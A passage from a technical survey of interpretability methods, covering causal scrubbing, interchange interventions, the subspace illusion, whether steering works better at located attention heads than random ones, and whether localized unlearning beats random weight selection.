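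### Testing an algorithm with interchange interventions

Activation patching, or interchange intervention, can also test a claim about an algorithm directly. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) develops a framework for mechanistic interpretability in which researchers pair parts of the network with variables in a proposed algorithm. They then patch both with values from the same donor input and compare the results.

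Suppose a network adds three numbers, x + y + z, and someone claims it first computes s = x + y at a certain site. The original input is (1, 2, 3), with the answer 6, and the donor input is (4, 5, 6), with the answer 15. If the site holds s, patching in the donor's activation should change s from 3 to 9. The network should then add the original z and output 12. Neither input gives 12, so this test is more demanding than checking whether a patch moves the answer towards the donor's.

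The researcher still has to guess which variables to look for and where in the network. According to Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations*, testing the wrong pairings of variable and location can miss structure that is present. A failed test therefore counts against the pairing tested, but not necessarily against the algorithm.

### Causal scrubbing

Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) tests a whole hypothesis at once. A researcher draws a graph of the proposed computation and matches its parts to parts of the network. The graph implies that some activations are interchangeable. The method replaces all of these with values from randomly chosen inputs, working back from the output, and measures how much of the network's performance remains.

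For example, suppose a network receives three numbers. Under the hypothesis, component A checks whether the first is above 3, component B checks whether the second is above 3, and the output depends on whether either check succeeds. When the network runs on (5, 6, 7), the method may replace A's activation with the one from a run on (8, 0, 4), because 8 is also above 3. If a component is irrelevant under the hypothesis, the method may replace its activation with the one from a run on any input. If the hypothesis is right, none of these swaps should hurt performance.

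Redwood Research tried the method on a small transformer that judges whether a string of parentheses is balanced. A score of 100% means normal performance, and 0% matches the loss when the labels are shuffled. A hypothesis about how two heads count parentheses scored 88%, and one about how a third head checks the nesting scored 84%. Combining them lowered the score to 72%, because a more specific hypothesis permits more swaps. A percentage that sounds high can correspond to poor performance. At 72%, the network's loss was 1.22, compared with 0.57 for a model that ignores its input and always gives the same probability.

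The method also helped improve a hypothesis. In a two-layer model, the standard account of induction heads, which continue repeated text, recovered only 35% of the performance. Revising the account to let the heads match longer sequences and receive information by additional routes raised this to 86%.

Variengien, who helped discover the name circuit in GPT-2 small, later tested it with causal scrubbing. When all the MLP layers could pass information along, the circuit kept 50% of the logit difference, compared with 87% in the original test. A version that allowed fewer routes through the MLP layers kept 22%. Results varied greatly across the 100 prompts, with standard deviations of 57 and 64 percentage points.

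Variengien attributes the lower scores to two things. Substituting activations from random prompts does more damage here than substituting average activations, and the original test chose which heads to keep but not which routes between them. In that test, a name-copying head could therefore receive correct information by a route that the proposed circuit does not include. Variengien concludes that the explanation is worse than one would expect from the 87%, but still one of the best small sets of routes for describing the behaviour.

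### What these tests can miss

A high causal scrubbing score does not guarantee a correct hypothesis. Redwood Research points out that the method cannot distinguish two features that always occur together in the data. Like other circuit tests, it can also give too high a score to a hypothesis that leaves out components with negative effects.

Errors can also cancel out. Suppose inputs are pairs of bits and the correct output is 1 when the bits differ. A poorly trained network always returns the first bit, so it is right half the time. A researcher wrongly hypothesizes that it returns the second bit. Causal scrubbing then replaces the first bit with a random one and keeps the second. The network is still right half the time, so the hypothesis gets a perfect score even though it mispredicts the network's output on half of the inputs. Comparing the network's output on each input with the hypothesis's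 prediction, instead of with the correct label, would expose the mistake.

A good causal scrubbing score supports an algorithm only down to the level of detail in the hypothesis. The one-step hypothesis "sort the list" fits any sorting algorithm, but a reader commenting on *Practical pitfalls of causal scrubbing* says the method can tell two sorting algorithms apart if the hypothesis spells out their separate steps.

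It is also unclear how high a score has to be. One of the method's developers later wrote that they no longer knew how to interpret figures such as 50%. Redwood Research abandoned interpretability research a few months later, partly because of the low scores. Researchers who need only a rough account may reasonably disagree with its judgement about whether faithful explanations of large models are feasible.

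### The subspace illusion

Features such as the position of a name may correspond to a direction in a component's activations and not to the whole component. Researchers therefore also patch along single directions. For a direction v of length 1, let p be the size of an activation's projection onto v. Patching from prompt A into prompt B then gives

patched activation = activation on B + (p on A − p on B) v

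One way to find the direction v is to search automatically for one along which patching changes the output as a hypothesis predicts. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows that such a search can succeed without finding anything the model uses.

Here is an invented example with two-number activations. The first number is 1 on prompt A and −1 on prompt B, but no later component reads it. Later components do read the second number, which is 0 on both prompts. Neither number explains why the model answers the two prompts differently. Now take v = (1, 1)/√2, which mixes them:

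| Part patched from A into B | Activation before | Activation after | Change in the number that later layers read |
|---|---|---|---|
| First number only | (−1, 0) | (1, 0) | 0 |
| Second number only | (−1, 0) | (−1, 0) | 0 |
| Whole activation | (−1, 0) | (1, 0) | 0 |
| Direction v | (−1, 0) | (0, 1) | 1 |

Only the patch along v changes what later layers receive. The prompts differ in the unread number, and the patch uses that difference to set the second number to a value it has on neither prompt. This activates a pathway that was inactive in both runs.

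MLP layers leave a lot of room for this, because their hidden activations have more dimensions than their output. In GPT-2 small, 3,072 neurons feed an output of 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the neurons' activations have no effect on it. Makelov and colleagues found a direction in one MLP layer that seemed to encode the positions of the names in the two-name task, although Wang and colleagues had found that this layer contributed almost nothing to the task. Makelov and colleagues also prove that patching along one direction is approximately equivalent to a rank-one change of weights. An edit like ROME's could therefore work by activating a dormant pathway, whether or not the model stores the fact in the edited layer.

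Some of these results may not deserve the name "illusion". In the invented example, the activation (1, 0) is also the sum of (½, ½) and (½, −½). Both parts differ between the prompts, and their effects on the second number cancel. On this description v does carry the information, and the patch has merely separated it from the part that cancels its effect. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that the two descriptions are mathematically equivalent. They favour the "illusion" description because the other would require perfectly cancelling pairs in practically every MLP layer between two communicating components, which they find implausible. This is a judgement about how models are likely to work, and the patching result alone cannot settle it.

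Two checks help. The first is to patch the whole component, since a direction with a much larger effect than the component containing it is suspicious. The second is to remove the part of v that later layers cannot read. In the example, this leaves only the second number, and patching that number does nothing. Makelov and colleagues also found a direction for name position that held up under further experiments, and they argue that patching directions in the residual stream is less prone to the illusion. They do not conclude that researchers should stop patching along directions.

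### When the pairing does the computation

A related problem affects interchange interventions if researchers can freely choose how to read variables from activations. In the network that adds three numbers, we can test for s = x + y in the input, before the network has computed anything. The input (x, y, z) contains the same information as (x + y, y, z), so we can rewrite it that way, swap in the donor's sum and convert back. If the original input is (1, 2, 3) and the donor's sum is 9, the rewritten input (3, 2, 3) becomes (9, 2, 3) after the swap and (7, 2, 3) after the conversion. The network then outputs 12, as the hypothesis predicts.

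The test passed at a site where the network has added nothing, because our rewriting did the addition. A linear rewriting was enough here, and more flexible ones could compute far more complicated variables from the input.

*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) proves that if two networks count as sharing an interpretation whenever some suitable set of variables exists, then any two networks with the same input-output behaviour share one. Questions about mechanism then become questions about behaviour. The paper concludes that researchers must fix the level of description in advance and restrict how they match it to the network. Tighter restrictions make a successful match more informative, but they may rule out the encoding the network uses.

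### Whether only one explanation fits

Several explanations can pass the same tests. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives a minimal example. A model copies its input X, which is 0 or 1, to two nodes A and B, and outputs 1 if either is 1. Keeping only A, only B, or both reproduces every output. Choosing the smallest circuit leaves A and B tied and wrongly excludes the pair that the model uses.

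Further interventions settle this case. With X = 0, setting A to 1 makes the full model output 1, but the circuit that contains only B still outputs 0, so it doesn't match the model. Setting B to 1 rules out the circuit that contains only A in the same way. Some apparent ambiguity therefore comes from testing only ordinary inputs, and disappears when the circuit must also match the model under intervention.

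Other ambiguity is harder to remove. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Méloux and colleagues (2025) trained small networks on Boolean functions so that they could list every possible explanation. When they found a circuit first and then interpreted it, they got several circuits that made no errors, and several interpretations of each. When they chose an algorithm first and then looked for it in the network, several algorithms passed the causal tests in the same network. Larger networks had many more valid explanations.

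Work from 2026 extends the question to pretrained language models, with mixed results. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* varied the inputs for the same task in Pythia models of up to 1.4 billion parameters. The search returned circuits with different components but interchangeable functions. This would make the exact list of components less important, since each list describes the same computation.

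*Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied the analysis instead, using choices a careful researcher could defend, and the resulting circuits were not interchangeable. The two findings are compatible, because changing the prompts and changing the method of analysis need not produce the same kind of variation. Together, they mean that researchers have to test whether two different circuits are equivalent rather than assume it.

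*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested every subset of selected groups of neurons in models from three families. Alternative explanations were common when a model's confidence in its answer was low and less common when it was high. In one experiment, setting neurons to zero led to completely different conclusions about them than replacing their activations with values from other inputs. Whether an explanation is unique may therefore depend on the prompt and the intervention as well as the model.

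Separately trained networks can do the same task with different circuits. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) trained 30 recurrent networks to track whether a sequence contained an odd or even number of ones, and all reached perfect accuracy. It then found the smallest set of hidden units in each network that could transfer this information from a donor more than 90% of the time. The set contained two units in ten networks, three in nineteen and four in one. These are differences between networks, not different explanations of one network, so a circuit found in one model is only a hypothesis about another.

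### When a partial account is enough

Researchers can reply that an explanation can be useful without being complete or unique. Wang and colleagues' circuit failed the hardest completeness tests, but they still used it to predict a new kind of error. Google DeepMind's team could not decode the lookup layers, but they identified where the sport becomes readable and which head reads it. They suggest treating the lookup as a black box and studying how later layers use its output, much as researchers already do with the initial token vectors.

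This reply is convincing when the purpose is clear and researchers test the account against it. One of the developers of causal scrubbing came to favour such tests, judging explanations by whether they help find inputs that make a model fail or distinguish between mechanisms it might be using. Researchers should also compare the account with simpler methods that use no circuit, since ordinary trial and error could have found Wang and colleagues' misleading prompts.

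How much an account can leave out depends on what it is used for. A researcher who wants to predict errors on a familiar type of sentence can tolerate several equivalent circuits and some unexplained components. Someone who wants to rule out a dangerous behaviour cannot, because the behaviour could depend on what the account omits. An auditor who must name the responsible components also needs to know whether another defensible analysis would give different ones.

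## Whether steering works better at located sites than at random ones

Researchers can try to steer a model through a group of components without being able to explain how the group works, usually by adding a vector to chosen activations. If steering certain attention heads makes a model's answers more truthful, those heads don't necessarily encode truthfulness. *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (Wang and Veitch, 2025) tested this inference on a well-known example. With the usual steering vector, heads chosen for their link to truthfulness did much better than random heads. When Wang and Veitch fitted the intervention to each set of heads, random heads often did just as well.

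Wang and Veitch describe a template that covers steering, ROME's edits and much other work. Researchers use some heuristic to pick a candidate site, collect the activations there and edit them. If the behaviour changes as expected, they take this as evidence that the site is responsible for it. The template does not require them to try the same edit at other sites.

### Inference-time intervention

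The example comes from Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Intervention*, who wanted LLaMA-7B to stop repeating common misconceptions. They used TruthfulQA, a benchmark of 817 questions that people often get wrong, each with several true and false answers. The model has 32 layers of 32 attention heads. Their method has five steps:

1. Run the model on each question followed by a true or a false answer, and save every head's output at the last token.
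2. For each head, train a probe to tell the true answers from the false ones. Many probes did no better than guessing, while the best was right 83.3% of the time.
3. Select the heads with the most accurate probes. Li and colleagues settled on 48.
4. For each selected head, subtract its average output on false answers from its average output on true ones. This gives a direction θ.
5. While the model writes an answer, add ασθ to the head's output at every token. Here σ is the standard deviation of the head's outputs along θ, and α is a strength found by trial and error.

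The main score multiplies truthfulness by informativeness, because a model could be perfectly truthful by always replying "I have no comment." Steering raised this score from 30.5% to 42.3%. Random directions reached only 31.2%, and steering all the heads reached 35.4%.

Neither comparison tests location by steering randomly chosen heads. Using random directions tests the choice of vector, while steering every head changes both how many heads are steered and which ones. Li and colleagues did not claim to understand mechanistically what the intervention does inside the model.

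### Random heads with the usual vector

Wang and Veitch repeated the method on Alpaca-7B, a version of LLaMA-7B trained to follow instructions, using the 16 heads, out of 1,024, with the most accurate probes. They then drew 16 random sets of 16 heads, computed steering vectors for them in the same way, and tried a range of strengths. Steering worked significantly better on the heads chosen by probe accuracy (p = 1.6 × 10⁻⁸). Steering the random heads often had no noticeable effect on truthfulness.

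A study that stopped here would have passed a random-location control. But the probes and the steering vectors come from the same activations, so a head with a poor probe will usually get a poor vector too. *IDEEA* (2026) still selects heads by probe accuracy, and it leaves out those near chance level on the grounds that their vectors are noisy and harm the model without producing the intended change.

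The handicap can be large. Each head's output in Alpaca-7B has 128 dimensions. Suppose that pushing one head's output along a direction u would make answers more truthful, but that the head's average output is the same for true and false answers. Any measured difference between the averages is then sampling noise, and its direction is arbitrary. In 128 dimensions, an arbitrary direction typically has a cosine with u of about ±1/√128, or ±0.09. Less than a tenth of the push is then along u, and half the time that part makes answers less truthful. Steering with the measured difference therefore fails at this head, even though steering along u would work.

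### Fitting an intervention to each site

To remove this handicap, Wang and Veitch looked for the best intervention at each set of heads. They paired true answers y⁺ with false answers y⁻ to the same question x and trained on the pairs with a preference objective called IPO. If π₀ is the original model and π the edited one, let

r = log [π(y⁺|x) / π₀(y⁺|x)] − log [π(y⁻|x) / π₀(y⁻|x)].

The quantity r measures how far the edit has shifted the model towards the true answer. Training minimizes (r − 1/(2τ))², which moves r towards a target of 1/(2τ) and penalizes overshooting it. The experiments used values of τ from 0.1 to 0.5, so the target ranged from 5 down to 1.

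They first trained a rank-one change to the attention output matrix in every layer, without restricting which heads it could affect. This worked far better than inference-time intervention, with almost no trade-off between truthfulness and informativeness. They treated this result as the standard for tuning the whole model, although they kept the MLP layers fixed.

Confining the change to chosen heads takes one more step. Let o be the outputs of all the heads in a layer, stacked into one vector, and W the matrix that writes them into the residual stream. A rank-one change replaces W with W + baᵀ, which alters the layer's output by (a·o)b. The vector b is a direction in the residual stream and doesn't belong to any particular head. Wang and Veitch therefore replaced b with Wb:

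change in the layer's output = (a·o)Wb = (a·o) Σₕ Wₕbₕ

The vector bₕ is added to the output of head h, in the same place where inference-time intervention adds its own vector, and a·o sets the strength. Setting bₕ to 0 for all heads except the chosen ones limits the added vectors to those heads.

The strength, however, depends on the outputs of all 32 heads in the layer, so a random head that carries nothing about truthfulness can still get a push whose size depends on information in the other heads. Wang and Veitch let the strength vary to get closer to the best possible intervention. A constant strength, which they note could be used instead, would have made a cleaner test of location.

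### What the fitted interventions achieved

The fitted intervention at the 16 probed heads worked about as well as tuning the whole model, but fitted interventions were often just as effective at the same random sets of heads that had done badly before. If Wang and Veitch had tried only the probed heads, their result would have looked like excellent evidence that truthfulness is located there.

Intervening on 16 heads may be flexible enough to install any behaviour, so Wang and Veitch sampled 24 single heads at random and fitted an intervention to each. Interventions on five of these heads matched tuning the whole model, and none of the five heads had an accurate probe.

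If that sample is typical, about 200 of the model's 1,024 heads would be good enough alone, although with only 24 draws the number could plausibly be anywhere from 90 to 400. This would also explain the result for larger sets. If a fifth of all heads are good enough alone, a random set of 16 will contain at least one of them about 98% of the time, since 1 − (19/24)¹⁶ ≈ 0.98. Location still matters for steering, since 19 of the 24 heads fell short, but accurate probes weren't needed to find good ones.

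Steering at the probed heads would probably have succeeded whether or not truthfulness was located there, so its success is very weak evidence for that location. A fitted intervention may produce the behaviour through a mechanism the model does not normally use. The probed heads may still play a part in truthful answers.

Even at a single site, a steering vector that works need not match the model's own encoding. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) studies models that learn what a codename refers to, such as "City 12345" for London. The obvious steering vector is the activation for the real concept minus the activation for the codename, and it works well in early layers. Trained vectors are usually very different from it, and repeating the training with another random seed gives noticeably different vectors.

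### What remained special about the probed heads

The probed heads kept a slight advantage on multiple-choice scores, though a smaller one than with the usual vectors. These scores compare the probabilities of fixed answers, so a model can rank a true answer above a false one and still write something else if it assigns both a low probability. Wang and Veitch suggest that the probed heads may have some special connection to what the model "knows", even though they have none to what it writes, but they caution that their results are not rigorous evidence for this.

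They point out that nobody could monitor truthfulness by watching a few heads if changes in unrelated heads can alter it just as much. Such monitoring would require the location to be unique, or at least necessary.

### How far this applies to sites found by patching

The heads in this experiment were found with probes, which give weaker evidence than patching that the model uses a site. Heads found by patching might therefore steer better than random heads even with fitted interventions, but Wang and Veitch did not test this.

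Their logical point applies however researchers found the site, whether by probing or by patching. If steering works equally well at random sites, its success at the chosen site adds no support for that choice.

Patching can also produce the false contrast, because a patch is a special case of steering. Replacing a corrupted activation with a clean one is the same as adding the difference between them. Where the two activations are equal, that difference is zero and the patch has no effect. A patching heatmap ranks sites by the effect of one particular vector at each, so a site with no patching effect may still be a good place to steer with a different vector.

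The closest test of causally selected heads is in *Activation Steering via Generative Causal Mediation*, by Sankaranarayanan, Zur and colleagues (2026). They measured how strongly each component mediates the difference between two kinds of long response, such as verse and prose, and steered the strongest mediators. For refusal, sycophancy and style in three language models, steering a small set of heads chosen this way worked better than steering heads chosen by probes. Causal evidence seems to be a better guide than probing, but this comparison doesn't show how much either method improves on steering random heads with fitted vectors.

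### LoFiT and the case for choosing heads

Yin, Ye and Durrett (2024) reached a more favourable conclusion about localization in *LoFiT*, which also trains its vectors. LoFiT first learns scaling factors for the outputs of all attention heads, with a penalty that keeps most factors small, and selects the 3% of heads with the largest factors. It then discards the factors and trains one constant vector for each selected head.

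To test the selection, they trained vectors for the same number of heads chosen in other ways. They used Gemma-7B, Llama 2-7B and Llama 2-13B on three tasks: TruthfulQA, reasoning from invented facts (MQuAKE) and working out family relationships (CLUTRR). These are the accuracies averaged over the three models:

| Task | No steering | Random heads | Heads with the best probes | LoFiT's heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
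| TruthfulQA | 29.7 | 52.0 | 56.8 | 58.4 |
| MQuAKE | 22.5 | 68.1 | 72.5 | 73.0 |
| CLUTRR | 63.2 | 88.2 | 86.4 | 88.7 |
| Average | 38.5 | 69.4 | 71.9 | 73.4 |

Steering the probed heads improved performance by 34.9 points, and steering random heads improved it by 30.9 points, 89% as much. On CLUTRR, the probed heads did slightly worse than random ones.

Yin and colleagues also trained vectors for one task at the heads selected for another. On TruthfulQA and MQuAKE, this consistently worked worse than using the task's own heads, by up to 10 points on TruthfulQA. With Llama 2-13B, it sometimes did worse than using random heads. On CLUTRR, heads selected for other tasks again worked about as well as its own. So LoFiT doesn't just find heads that are easy to train for any task.

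The two studies differ in several ways that could explain their different emphasis:

| | Wang and Veitch | LoFiT |
|---|---|---|
| How they chose the heads | Probes | Scaling factors learned on the task, with probes as a comparison |
| What they trained | A vector for each head, with a strength that depends on the whole layer | A constant vector for each head |
| Models | Alpaca-7B, trained to follow instructions | Three base models |
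| Main measure on TruthfulQA | Truthfulness and informativeness of written answers | Multiple choice |

Part of the difference between LoFiT's results and Wang and Veitch's comes from the measure used. LoFiT's advantage on TruthfulQA is in multiple choice, where Wang and Veitch's probed heads also did better than random ones. But LoFiT's heads also beat random ones by about 5 points on MQuAKE, which requires the exact answer. LoFiT's use of constant vectors may matter too, because its random heads could not use the rest of their layer to set the steering strength.

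I see no contradiction between the results, because they answer different questions.

In Wang and Veitch's tests, steering random heads worked well enough that success at a site does not show that the site encodes the behaviour. Yin and colleagues instead looked for the heads that give the highest score, and a good choice added a few points. Their method also selects the places where training changes the model most, and the original model need not compute anything there.

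### Random directions and a small trial push

Many steering studies use random directions as their control, as Li and colleagues did. In *Predictive Memory Localization*, Jing, Tian and colleagues (2026) ran a large experiment of this kind and also tested whether localization measures predict where steering will work. For each of 3,000 questions, they fitted several directions at two layers of Qwen3-1.7B-Base and added them to the residual stream at different strengths. They counted an intervention as a clean success if it shifted the model's preference between a right and a wrong answer by more than a threshold set from random directions, without comparable damage to related or general knowledge.

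At layer 7, the best kind of fitted direction produced a clean success on 12.3% of questions, compared with 8.9% for random directions. The random figure is well above zero because the threshold lets through about 5% of random pushes towards the right answer and 5% away from it.

They then tried to predict the outcomes at higher strengths. The score below is the chance that the predictor ranks a case where the outcome occurs above one where it does not, so random guessing would score 0.5.

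| Information available to the predictor | Score |
|---|---|
| The model's initial preferences, the method, the layer and the type of question | 0.686 |
| The same, plus localization measures such as how well the direction separates right from wrong statements | 0.688 |
| The first row, plus the response to a push of strength 0.1 | 0.848 |

The localization measures added almost nothing to predictions of steering's effect, while a small trial push improved them a great deal. A weak push should predict the effect of a stronger one in the same direction, but the comparison is still useful for deciding how to use computing time. The experiment steered only at two layers selected beforehand, so it provides little evidence about whether steering works better at located layers than at random ones. Jing and colleagues also measured preferences between given answers. When they tested free writing,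 steering did not reliably turn wrong answers into right ones.

### Random locations in newer studies

*Fine-Grained Activation Steering* (2026) includes a random-location control. It adjusts individual activations in Gemma2-9B-it and averages accuracy over commonsense and mathematics questions. Steering the located activations gave 83.96% accuracy, compared with 79.08% for random ones and 83.12% for those located by an older method. The gap of nearly 5 points between located and random activations shows that location matters for this way of steering. The study calculates its adjustments by a rule instead of optimizing them for each site, so the result resembles the contrast that Wang and Veitch saw before they fitted anything.

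Choosing components well is still useful for steering. *REAL* (Zhan et al., 2026) reports that a better selection method improved truthfulness by 20% on average relative to inference-time intervention. But a small set of heads is not always enough. *Steering off Course* (2025) examines function vectors, which researchers build from the outputs of selected heads to make a model perform a task. Some tasks worked best with few heads, but translation out of English improved with 64 or 128.

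Kadir and Sonntag (2026), in *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?*, compared located attention heads with many random sets of heads in Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that takes images and text. They used 12 versions of a method that selects 100 heads by how much they attend to the relevant part of an image. They steered the model by changing where the heads attend, rather than by adding a vector to the heads' outputs. Each test image contained four pictures, one for each possible answer. The steering score is the probability of the correct answer when the heads are steered to the correct picture, minus its probability when they are steered to a wrong one.

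None of the 12 sets steered significantly better than random sets drawn from the same layers. The results were different when Kadir and Sonntag masked the image from the heads and measured how much the probability of the right answer fell, after subtracting the fall on unrelated images. These are the figures for the set with the largest masking effect:

| Test | Located heads | Average of random sets |
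|---|---|---|
| Steering | 0.148 | 0.147 |
| Masking | 0.126 | −0.001 |

The model therefore depended on these heads much more than on random ones, but steering them gave no better control over its answers. A steering test alone would not have distinguished them from random heads.

The random steering scores also varied widely, from −0.34 to 0.84 for individual sets. Two earlier studies of such heads had each used only one random set for comparison, and with this much variation, a single set could make almost any choice of heads look good or bad. Kadir and Sonntag used the default strength from earlier work, which is so high that the steered heads attend to almost nothing but the chosen picture. A small trial suggested that several located sets might do better than random ones at lower strength.

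### Side effects

The choice of location may affect what steering damages more than whether it works. *Steering at the Source* (2026) reports that steering a few heads connected with style and persona degrades the text much less than steering the residual stream. *Steer2Edit* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) turns a steering vector into small weight edits at the heads and neurons most aligned with it. At equal performance on other tasks, these edits improved safety by up to 17.2% and truthfulness by 9.8% compared with ordinary steering.

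In both results, intervening on a small, selected set of components works better than intervening broadly. This could be because a small set disturbs less of the model, which would also be true of a small random set. A comparison with random sets of the same size is needed to test whether the selection itself helps.

### The control a convincing study needs

To show that a located site is special for steering, a study should compare it with many random sites and give every site the same chance to succeed:

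1. Draw random sets with the same number of heads in each layer as the located set. With R random sets, of which b score at least as high as the located one, the p-value is (b + 1)/(R + 1). Twenty sets can give a value no lower than 0.048, and 250 sets can reach 0.004.
2. Fit the intervention separately at every set, on the same data, and confine both the vectors and their strengths to the heads in that set.
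3. Match the number of trained values. *LocUS* (2026) points out that steering several heads with a full-sized vector each gives them more adjustable numbers than a single vector for a layer, which inflates the comparison.
4. Give the random sets the same amount of tuning. In *Language Steering for Multilingual In-Context Learning* (2026), random vectors came within 0.19 to 1.29 points of the real ones on one benchmark, because the search over layers, positions and strengths partly made up for their random direction.
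5. Score written answers as well as multiple choice, and measure damage to other abilities across a range of strengths.

The study should report results with both the usual vector and the fitted one. If the located heads outperform random ones only with the usual vector, they are a good source of steering vectors but no better than random heads as places to steer. If they also outperform random heads with the fitted vector, they are better places to steer. To test whether the model normally relies on the located heads, the study would also have to disable them and the same random sets, then compare how much the behaviour degrades.

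## Whether unlearning needs the right location

Steering only has to change what a model does, but machine unlearning is meant to remove the influence of chosen training data, such as someone's phone number, and leave the rest of what the model learned intact. The forget set is the data whose influence should be removed, and the retain set is the data whose influence should be kept. Ideally, the model then behaves as if it had never seen the forget set. Retraining from scratch without that data would achieve this but costs too much for large models, so researchers change the existing model's weights instead.

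Some unlearning methods update only part of a model, on the assumption that particular weights hold the information to be removed. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, calls this a critical assumption and warns that knowledge seems to be widely distributed across layers. Several recent studies test the assumption by training facts into weights chosen in advance, so that the location is known. Their results seem to conflict, partly because they measure different kinds of forgetting.

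### Suppressing an answer and removing the information

A model can stop giving an answer while its weights still contain the information. Suppose neuron A adds 4 to the logit of a person's phone number whenever that person's name appears. Unlearning could remove the information by setting A's contribution to 0. Or it could leave A alone and train neuron B, which responds to direct questions about phone numbers, to subtract 4. When a prompt asks directly for the person's number, A and B together add 0 to the logit under either method. On other prompts that include the name, they add 0 under the first method and 4 under the second.

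| Method | Direct question | A form with the name filled in | Direct question, after B weakens to −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removal (A set to 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Suppression (B subtracts 4) | 0 | 4 | 3 |

B does not respond to the form, so the form can distinguish the two methods, while the direct question can't. B might also weaken if someone trained the model to answer questions about other people's phone numbers. The forgotten number would then come back, even though the new training text never contained it.

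Retraining can therefore expose suppression, as it did for the edits based on causal tracing. If the retraining text includes part of the forget set, even a model that had never seen the data would learn something from it, so the test needs a reference. *Spectral Unlearning* (2026) uses a model trained only on the retain set. It retrains each unlearned model on a tenth of the forget set and tracks the extraction strength:

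extraction strength = 1 − the share of the answer that the model must be given before it completes the rest

If a model needs the first 3 tokens of a 10-token answer to complete it, the extraction strength is 0.7. The reference model's extraction strength stayed low throughout retraining. For every unlearning objective in the study, updates that used the structure of whole weight matrices left less information recoverable than updates that treated each weight separately. A fair comparison of locations therefore has to use the same objective and the same kind of update at every location.

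### Located weights against random ones

Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, ran the random-location control that many unlearning studies lack. They made two models forget a tenth of TOFU, a set of 4,000 questions and answers about fictitious authors, by training only 10% of the models' value vectors. A value vector is what one MLP neuron adds to the residual stream when it is active. Together, these vectors form the kind of matrix that ROME edits.

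Three existing methods, none of which uses patching, chose which vectors to train. Activations ranks the vectors by how active they are on the forget set. MemFlex selects vectors whose gradients on the forget set are large and point in a different direction from those on the retain set. WAGLE estimates how much each weight contributes to forgetting and subtracts a penalty for harm to the retain set.

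More forgetting usually means more damage, so comparing models at a single arbitrary point can mislead. Lee and colleagues blended each unlearned model with the original in different proportions and plotted how much each blend forgot against how much it retained. A larger area under this curve means a better trade-off. They also compared TOFU's forget quality score when general usefulness had fallen to 95% of its original level. This score is negative here, and values closer to 0 are better.

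| Vectors trained | Llama-3.1-8B: area | Llama-3.1-8B: forget quality | OLMo2-7B: area | OLMo2-7B: forget quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.529 | −14.87 | 0.582 | −14.13 |
| Activations | 0.522 | −16.84 | 0.542 | −14.44 |
| MemFlex | 0.491 | −15.97 | 0.508 | −16.53 |
| WAGLE | 0.525 | −16.61 | 0.517 | −15.17 |

Random vectors did best on all four measures. In two follow-up tests, one with 5% of the vectors and one with a different objective, WAGLE had a slightly larger area than random selection but worse forget quality. WAGLE was designed to select individual weights and train most of them. When Lee and colleagues used it that way, training 80% of the weights, random selection did better on both measures.

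### The same comparison with a known location

These methods might have failed because they chose the wrong vectors. To rule this out, Lee and colleagues created a known location:

1. They trained a model on the retain set only, using all its weights. This model is also the ideal result of unlearning.
2. They chose 10% of the value vectors at random and trained only those on the forget set.
3. They unlearned the forget set by training either the same vectors or an equal number of random vectors from elsewhere in the model.

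They repeated this with four unlearning objectives, two models and five random seeds. The known location did better in nine of the 16 comparisons between average scores, and the random location did better in seven. None of the differences was statistically significant (every p-value was above 0.3). The average area never differed by more than 0.007 between the two locations, although it ranged from 0.437 to 0.639 across objectives and models. Five seeds may be too few to detect a small benefit from using the known location, but the choice of objective clearly mattered far more.

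In another test, they trained the vectors to reproduce the MLP outputs of the model that had never seen the forget set. The random vectors could reproduce these outputs about as well as the vectors that had learned the forget set.

Lee and colleagues conclude that effective unlearning does not depend on changing one fixed set of weights. Their experiment supports this well for suppression. When they trained the random vectors, the vectors that had learned the forget set stayed frozen and kept what they had learned, so the other vectors must have compensated for them. This would hardly differ from removal if the compensation worked on every possible input, but training enforces it only on the examples used. The scores also describe the models' outputs only before any retraining, so it remains open whether the information is easier to recover after training at the wrong location.

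### The gains reported for CLUE

*CLUE* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025; ICLR 2026) reached a more favourable conclusion about localization. The method searches for the circuit the model uses on the forget set and the one it uses on the retain set. It labels connections as AND or OR by noising and denoising, then writes both circuits as a logical formula in which the forget circuit must fail and the retain circuit must keep working.

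A solver then sorts the components. Some can change without harming the retain circuit, and CLUE trains these only to forget. Others must change for the forget circuit to fail but stay the same for the retain circuit to work, and CLUE trains these to forget and retain at once. It freezes the rest of the model.

The table shows the results of attempts to make Zephyr-7B forget knowledge useful for cyberattacks but keep its ability to classify a sentence's sentiment. Forgetting is 1 minus accuracy on the forget set, and the other two scores are accuracies.

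| Method | Weights trained | Forgetting | Retained task | Unrelated tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | – | 0.445 | 0.727 | 0.624 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 100% | 0.672 | 0.632 | 0.352 |
| WAGLE | 90% | 0.708 | 0.771 | 0.384 |
| CLUE | 58% | 0.733 | 0.910 | 0.388 |

CLUE made the model forget more than the other methods did, and the model scored much higher on the retained task. But that score was well above the original model's, so it partly measures what the model learned from extra training. Performance on unrelated tasks fell nearly as much with CLUE as with the other methods.

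In one control, Chen and colleagues trained all the weights in the second stage instead of only the conflicting components. The retained-task score fell by 0.264, while forgetting fell by only 0.005. In another, they compared CLUE with other localization methods at equal shares of trained weights, from 10% to 90%, and reported that CLUE performed better throughout.

The 2025 version of the paper doesn't compare CLUE with an equal-sized random selection or include a retraining test. WAGLE, the strongest competitor in the table, did no better than randomly chosen weights in Lee and colleagues' experiments, so beating it doesn't show that CLUE would beat a random selection. Training fewer weights may have protected the retained task, regardless of which ones were chosen.

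CLUE's analysis also gives little reason to expect a separate store of dangerous knowledge. In this example, it classed 3.7% of components as to be trained only for forgetting and 44% as conflicting. These shares depend on how large a circuit the search keeps, but the overlap with sentiment classification, an unrelated task, is surprisingly large.

### Personal data trained into preset weights

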